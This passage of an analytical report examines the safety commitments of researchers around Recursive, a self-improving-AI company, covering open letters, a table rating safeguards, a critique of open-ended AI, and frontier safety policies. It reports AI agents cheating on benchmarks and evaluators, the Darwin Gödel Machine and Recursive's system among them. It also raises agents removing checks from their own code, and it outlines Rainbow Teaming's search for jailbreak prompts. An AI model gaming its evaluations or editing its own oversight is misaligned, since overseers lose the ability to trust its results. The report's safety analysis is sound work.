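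There is no later statement from Soros to compare with the 2017 essay, so it is unclear whether she still holds the same view.

### What the signatures show

Three public statements might seem to offer a simpler test, but they ask for very different things.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't call for a halt to any activity, so someone could sign it and still found an AI company.

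The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is much more demanding. According to the online overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A founder of Recursive who signed it would be opposing the company's stated aim.

The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", takes a position between the two. It asks only for the tools to pace automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune lists the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among its signers. Founders of Recursive could therefore have signed it and continued their work.

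*Pacing the Frontier* had 867 named and 267 anonymous signers on July 28, the day of publication, according to a GitHub user's copy of the signatures (akrolsmir, 2026).

| Researcher | Main earlier writing on safety | Among the named signers on July 28? |
|---|---|---|
| Clune | 2019 essay, 2020 agenda | No |
| Ecoffet | 2020 agenda | Yes, at OpenAI |
| Lehman | 2017 essay, 2020 agenda | No |
| Stanley | 2017 essay | No |
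| Soros | 2017 essay | No |
| Hughes | 2024 paper | Yes, at Inherent |
| Rocktäschel | 2024 paper | No |

Socher's name isn't on the list either, but several people close to this group signed. They include Joost Huizinga, who did his doctorate with Clune and followed him to OpenAI; Tom Schaul of Google, another author of the 2024 paper; and Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who wrote the *Science* paper on extreme risks with Clune.

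The absence of a name from the list doesn't show that the person opposed the letter. They may not have heard about it in time, may have signed anonymously, or may have signed later, since the total soon passed 1,200. The letter was also only for employees of frontier AI companies. Clune and Rocktäschel were probably eligible, because the list includes people from small companies such as Inherent, but that is a guess about how the organizers applied their rule.

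Signing also spreads through workplaces. Anthropic employees account for 533 of the 1,134 signatures, or 47 percent. People whose colleagues are all signing have to decide whether to join them, a choice that may never come up at a company of a few dozen people.

### Stronger systems, wider acceptance or incentives?

At least three things could explain the pattern, and they don't exclude one another.

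The simplest explanation is that AI became much more powerful. Some of the July signers gave this as their reason. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google, said that even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, "the recent pace of progress has been a shock." Axios also connects the support for a slowdown to that summer's leaps in capability. This explanation fits Hughes reasonably well but doesn't fit Clune's worries, because he described the dangers in the most detail in 2019, when the systems were weakest. Stronger systems may explain why he decided to build the technology, since it looked feasible by 2026.

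Wider acceptance of Clune's concerns better explains his openness. In 2019 he expected many researchers to find them fantastical. Raising them had seemed to threaten his career, but it later helped. By 2023 he could list the conversation with Schumer among his awards and distinctions, and the next year the Center for AI Safety gave him computing resources worth about 423,000 Canadian dollars for safety research.

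But as worrying about self-improving AI became more accepted, so did building it. In 2026 the ICLR conference hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement, which gave an award to one of Clune's papers. A researcher who wanted to work on self-improving AI in 2019 would have needed an unusual employer, but by 2026 they could find investors, a conference audience and a cloud provider.

Incentives are another possible explanation. A founder has good reasons to describe the benefits more vividly than the dangers, which matches the differences between Clune's two essays. It is also easier for company leaders to agree that their work is dangerous than to agree to stop, which fits the pattern of support for open letters. The online overview notes that, apart from Elon Musk, the leaders of AI companies did not support a 2023 letter calling for a pause.

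Money can't be the full explanation, though. Many of the July signers work for companies with far more at stake than Recursive. Incentives can also depend on a company's position, since a leader may not mind if everyone slows down together, whereas a newcomer that promises the fastest path to superintelligence still has to catch up. People also choose employers partly based on their beliefs, so a founder may have started a company because they were already optimistic.

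Private records could help distinguish between these explanations. If stronger systems were the main cause, people with early access to unreleased models should have changed their views first, whoever employed them. Dated private notes from before and after each major model would show whether they did. If wider acceptance was more important, old emails should contain the worries that people later expressed in public. Clune wrote in 2019 that he had discussed his decision to publish at length with people who disagreed, so some record of those discussions may exist.

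A test of whether incentives influenced the researchers' positions would compare people who had similar views and then took different jobs. Hughes and Rocktäschel come close, since they wrote the same safety section and left the same company. But two people are far too few, and both now work at start-ups. It would help to know what each thought in the months before he left, and how much of his wealth depends on his company.

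Researchers could also provide better evidence by writing down in advance which experimental result or failure would make them stop. If it happened and they found a reason to continue, stronger systems and wider acceptance would be poor explanations for the change.

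## Were the proposed safeguards concrete?

If researchers write down in advance what would make them stop, other people can check whether they do. Most safety promises in this field are much harder to check. For example, a researcher who promises to be careful might build a strong sandbox and hire an outside reviewer, or might change nothing.

One way to compare the promises is to ask five questions about each:

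- What specific harm should it prevent?
- What exactly will people do?
- Who has to do it?
- What condition could an outsider check?
- Is there evidence that they did it?

This report set the standard used here, and the researchers never agreed to it. The standard measures only how concrete a safeguard is, and a concrete safeguard can still be much too weak.

| Proposal | Specific harm | Specific action | Person responsible | Checkable condition | Evidence it was done |
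|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's containment, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes, Ray's team | Yes | Partly, security testing was unfinished |
| Clune's essay, 2019 | Yes | Partly, more safety research | Partly, "each scientist" | No | Partly, he co-wrote an agenda |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes, a list of experiments | No | Partly, in two benchmarks | No |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
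| The AI Scientist's code, 2024 | Yes | Yes, but recommended afterward | Partly, whoever runs it | Yes | No |
| The AI Scientist's peer-review experiment, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly, unnamed supervisors | Partly | Partly |
| Recursive's pledges, 2026 | No | Partly, methods for finding faults | Partly, the whole company | No | No |

The peer-review experiment is the only one with five yeses. The team submitted three papers and withdrew them, as it had said it would. The rating may still seem generous, since the safeguards did nothing about papers from other teams.

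The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably deserves more credit for its safeguards. Its experiments ran under real limits, and the record of code changes showed that an agent had cheated. But the paper never says what finding would have stopped a run, and readers mostly have to trust its statement that people were supervising.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested experiments for anyone to try and didn't promise to run them themselves. Their proposals are fairly specific for a research agenda, but nobody appears to have run the strictest safety benchmark, so it hasn't yet served as a safeguard.

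The most concrete safeguards deal with the smallest harms. Lu and colleagues recommended a cap on disk storage, while Clune wrote that scientists must take precautions against a runaway intelligence. This is partly because a full disk is much easier to plan for. Conitzer argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about how recursive self-improvement is likely to turn out. But people can commit to specific safeguards for a system they don't understand, such as stopping it at fixed times to inspect it.

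### The critique by Sheth and colleagues

The fullest critique of open-ended AI's safety is *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and CISPA, a German computer-security institute. They still call open-ended AI promising, and they thank Joel Lehman for discussing the paper with them. They later gave it a firmer title, saying that safety must come before deployment.

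Engineers often define a safety failure as a departure from how a system should behave, but nobody can list such departures in advance for a system meant to produce unexpected results. Sheth and colleagues therefore define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks even when the system produces something new. By this definition, a developer with no way of managing serious risks has a safety problem even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

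They describe seven groups of risks:

- People can't predict what the system will produce. In ordinary training, the reward gives a rough idea of what an agent will do, but open-ended search has no such reward.
- Creativity conflicts with control, and the designers' guidance can go out of date as the system gains new skills.
- The system's goals may change while it runs, so a test it passed last month may no longer mean much. Agents that don't want to hurt anyone may also push one another into situations where they have to.
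- Investigators may never learn why something happened. They could change one starting condition and run the search again, but small differences snowball and hide the effect of that change.
- Products become more expensive to check as they get more complex, and nobody knows whether the search will find anything worth the cost.
- Speed, novelty and safety compete with one another.
- Inventions may arrive faster than society can adapt, and it may be unclear whom to blame for the harm they do. People may also gradually adjust their values to fit the system.

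The point about tests going out of date is probably the most useful, because it undermines any plan to approve a system once and then leave it running.

The claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which developers must always limit one of the three, is weaker. Developers often do face this choice. A drug company may search slowly so it can check every candidate, while a game studio can tolerate strange results. But Sheth and colleagues don't show that the choice is unavoidable. A quicker and more accurate way to check products could make a system faster and safer without making its products less novel.

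They also overstate the contrast between open-ended and ordinary AI. They describe ordinary systems as having fixed objectives and needing only occasional evaluation. But a coding assistant that remembers earlier jobs can change after its developer has tested it, even if it isn't open-ended.

### Are their proposals more concrete?

Sheth and colleagues propose many more safeguards than Hughes and colleagues did. A monitor that needs few resources could check everything the system makes and pass suspicious products to a reviewer that needs more. A second open-ended system could search for harmful products in advance, so that people could stop the main system when it got close to one. Developers could block actions with potentially catastrophic results and have the system try things out in a simulation instead. Testers could attack the whole search process, not just one finished model.

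They also suggest confining the search to an ε-ball, a small region where everything lies within a distance ε of some reference point. Suppose a designer can measure how different two products are and sets ε at 1. If the reference point is always the previous product, the search could be 1,000 away from its start after 1,000 steps and might gradually reach something dangerous. If every product must stay within 1 of a tested starting point, the search will probably stop producing surprises. Distance is also hard to measure usefully, since changing a single character in a program can create a security hole.

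Sheth and colleagues want funders to pay for safety research and governments to require audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems. They ask companies to test their safeguards rigorously and to assess catastrophic risks with outsiders. They also want the public to have a say, because only a few companies can afford to run these systems.

Judged by the five questions, Sheth and colleagues' safeguards are more concrete than those of Hughes and colleagues, mainly because they propose more specific actions and say which groups should take them. But they don't say how capable a system must be before it needs an audit, or what result would make it fail. The benchmarks in the 2020 agenda are clearer about what counts as failure.

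Sheth and colleagues acknowledge several objections. One is that too much caution will hold the field back. Another is that current systems are too weak to do much harm, which is less convincing now than it was in 2025 because AI agents have since broken into real organizations' computers. A third is that safeguards are futile because nobody can control open-ended systems, but being unable to control a dangerous system is a reason not to build it.

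### What has Recursive promised?

In May 2026, Recursive's home page had two sentences about safety. The company promised to "prioritize safety" throughout its work and said it must make sure its system helps humanity flourish by maximizing the benefits while reducing the risks. It named none of those risks. Elsewhere on the page, the company said it was time to "massively scale up safe, open-ended, recursively self-improving AI" but didn't explain what made such AI safe.

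In his essay on why he works on self-improving AI, Clune added that Recursive would "scale those efforts as needed" as the technology became more powerful. He didn't say who would decide how much safety work was needed. He probably means the promise sincerely, but the company could keep it by hiring either one more safety researcher or a hundred.

Recursive's July announcement was no more specific. Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026) says Recursive's AI runs experiments on "how to safely improve itself". In it, Socher said the company's research loops would run autonomously, but neither company said under what conditions someone would stop one.

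Recursive, Socher's company, has been much more specific about cheating on benchmarks. When it published its first results in June, it explained that its system checks each apparent improvement for cheating before counting it. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, a summary of the company's article, reports that Recursive found attempts to cheat on all three benchmarks. Some of the programs for graphics chips stored earlier answers, kept information they should have discarded, or exploited the way the test measured time. Recursive responded with stricter automated checks and kept revising them with help from people and AI.

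These checks would do well on the yardstick because the company described the problem and its response, and released materials that let outsiders inspect the results. They could also matter for safety, because a self-improving system that fools its evaluator will keep building on changes that don't work. But the checks mainly protect the accuracy of the results, so they would let through a genuine improvement that was dangerous.

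Recursive doesn't appear to have published any level of ability that would trigger extra precautions, any plan for outside evaluation, or any condition for pausing. It may have internal rules, and a company this small doesn't need a long policy. But it says it is building superintelligence, and even a very short promise could be useful. For example, it could promise that no system may edit the code that evaluates it, and that if one does, a named person outside the research team will stop every run until an independent reviewer has read the logs.

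### What do larger developers promise?

Many larger companies publish a frontier safety policy that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By 2025, twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published such policies.

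The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2025, directly addresses what Recursive wants to build. It lists self-improvement as a risk category and defines a "critical" level. A model would reach that level if, for instance, it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Someone with access to the company's records could check whether a model had reached that level and whether OpenAI had stopped development.

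Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also defines what counts as AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Hyperdimensional reports that the company told potential investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition. The warning is informative because Anthropic had already written down what it would count as dramatic. Recursive could not give a comparable warning, because it hasn't said publicly how much acceleration would worry it.

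These policies have weaknesses too, since a threshold can be clear without anyone having to stop after crossing it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Outside evaluation is also less independent than it sounds. METR found that three of the policies expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is not a commitment to accept it. METR later studied Anthropic from the inside, but Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR could still tell the public that Anthropic had removed important evidence. No outside group has published a similar study of Recursive.

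Even a detailed policy won't satisfy people who think a company shouldn't do the work at all. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) called the pursuit of recursively self-improving AI "breakneck". Recursive has made the same technology its main purpose and has promised less in the way of safeguards.

### Does any law require more?

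California's SB 53 probably doesn't yet require Recursive, which has offices in San Francisco and London, to publish and follow a safety framework. The law, in force since January 2026, places this duty only on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Recursive was only just starting at the end of 2025, so it can't have had that much revenue. Its published model, Flint, runs on a laptop and almost certainly took far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

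If Recursive trained a model above the computing threshold, the California law would require it, whatever its revenue, to publish information about the model when releasing it and to report critical safety incidents to the state. But an automated research system can also run on models that other companies trained, in which case the threshold may be a poor guide to how capable the whole system is.

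The European Union's AI Act generally exempts research and development on a model before a company puts it on the market, which is when much of the recursive self-improvement would happen. Ordinary laws against fraud and negligence still apply to Recursive, but courts mostly use them after someone has been harmed.

### Can open-ended search make AI safer?

Clune claims that open-ended methods can find and help fix a model's weaknesses, and he gives three examples that he or others at Recursive worked on. One is Automated Capability Discovery, in which one model creates tasks that test what another can and can't do. Another is Foundation Model Self-Play, in which models create competing strategies, including attacks on a chatbot meant to keep a secret and defenses against those attacks.

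The third is Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues, including Rocktäschel, introduced in 2024. It keeps a grid of prompts, sorted by the kind of harm they ask for and the trick they use, such as role-play. The search then repeats these steps:

1. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a chosen square of the grid.
2. The model under test answers the new prompt.
3. A judge, which is also a language model, compares this answer with the one produced by the prompt already in that square.
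4. The prompt that produced the more harmful answer stays in the grid.

Because every square needs its own prompt, the search can't just repeat one good trick. Samvelyan and colleagues reported that the prompts got unsafe answers more than 90 percent of the time from every model they tested. They then trained a model to refuse such prompts, which made it much harder to trick without making it less useful for ordinary tasks.

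This is good evidence for Clune's claim about existing models, but much weaker evidence that the method could keep a self-improving system safe. In the basic version of Rainbow Teaming, the prompts evolve while the model under test stays the same, although NDTV describes it as two AI systems evolving together. A self-improving system would keep changing, so each new version would need a new search.

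Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system goes through 50 versions, each of which introduces one serious fault, and that a search has an independent 95 percent chance of catching each fault. The chance of catching all 50 is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent. Repeating the search on later versions might catch some of the missed faults, but not those the search cannot detect.

Rainbow Teaming looks for prompts that produce harmful answers. The most serious faults in a self-improving system may instead be actions, such as removing a check from its own code, and a search for bad prompts could miss these completely.

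Finding faults doesn't limit a system by itself. A developer could make it a limit with a rule that no new version may run until a search of a fixed size has failed to find a serious fault. The system would have to have no way to edit the search, the judge or the rule. Recursive has people who know how to build such a search, and outsiders could check whether the company followed the rule. Clune promised that Recursive would keep developing these methods, but he didn't say that the company would stop anything after a bad result.
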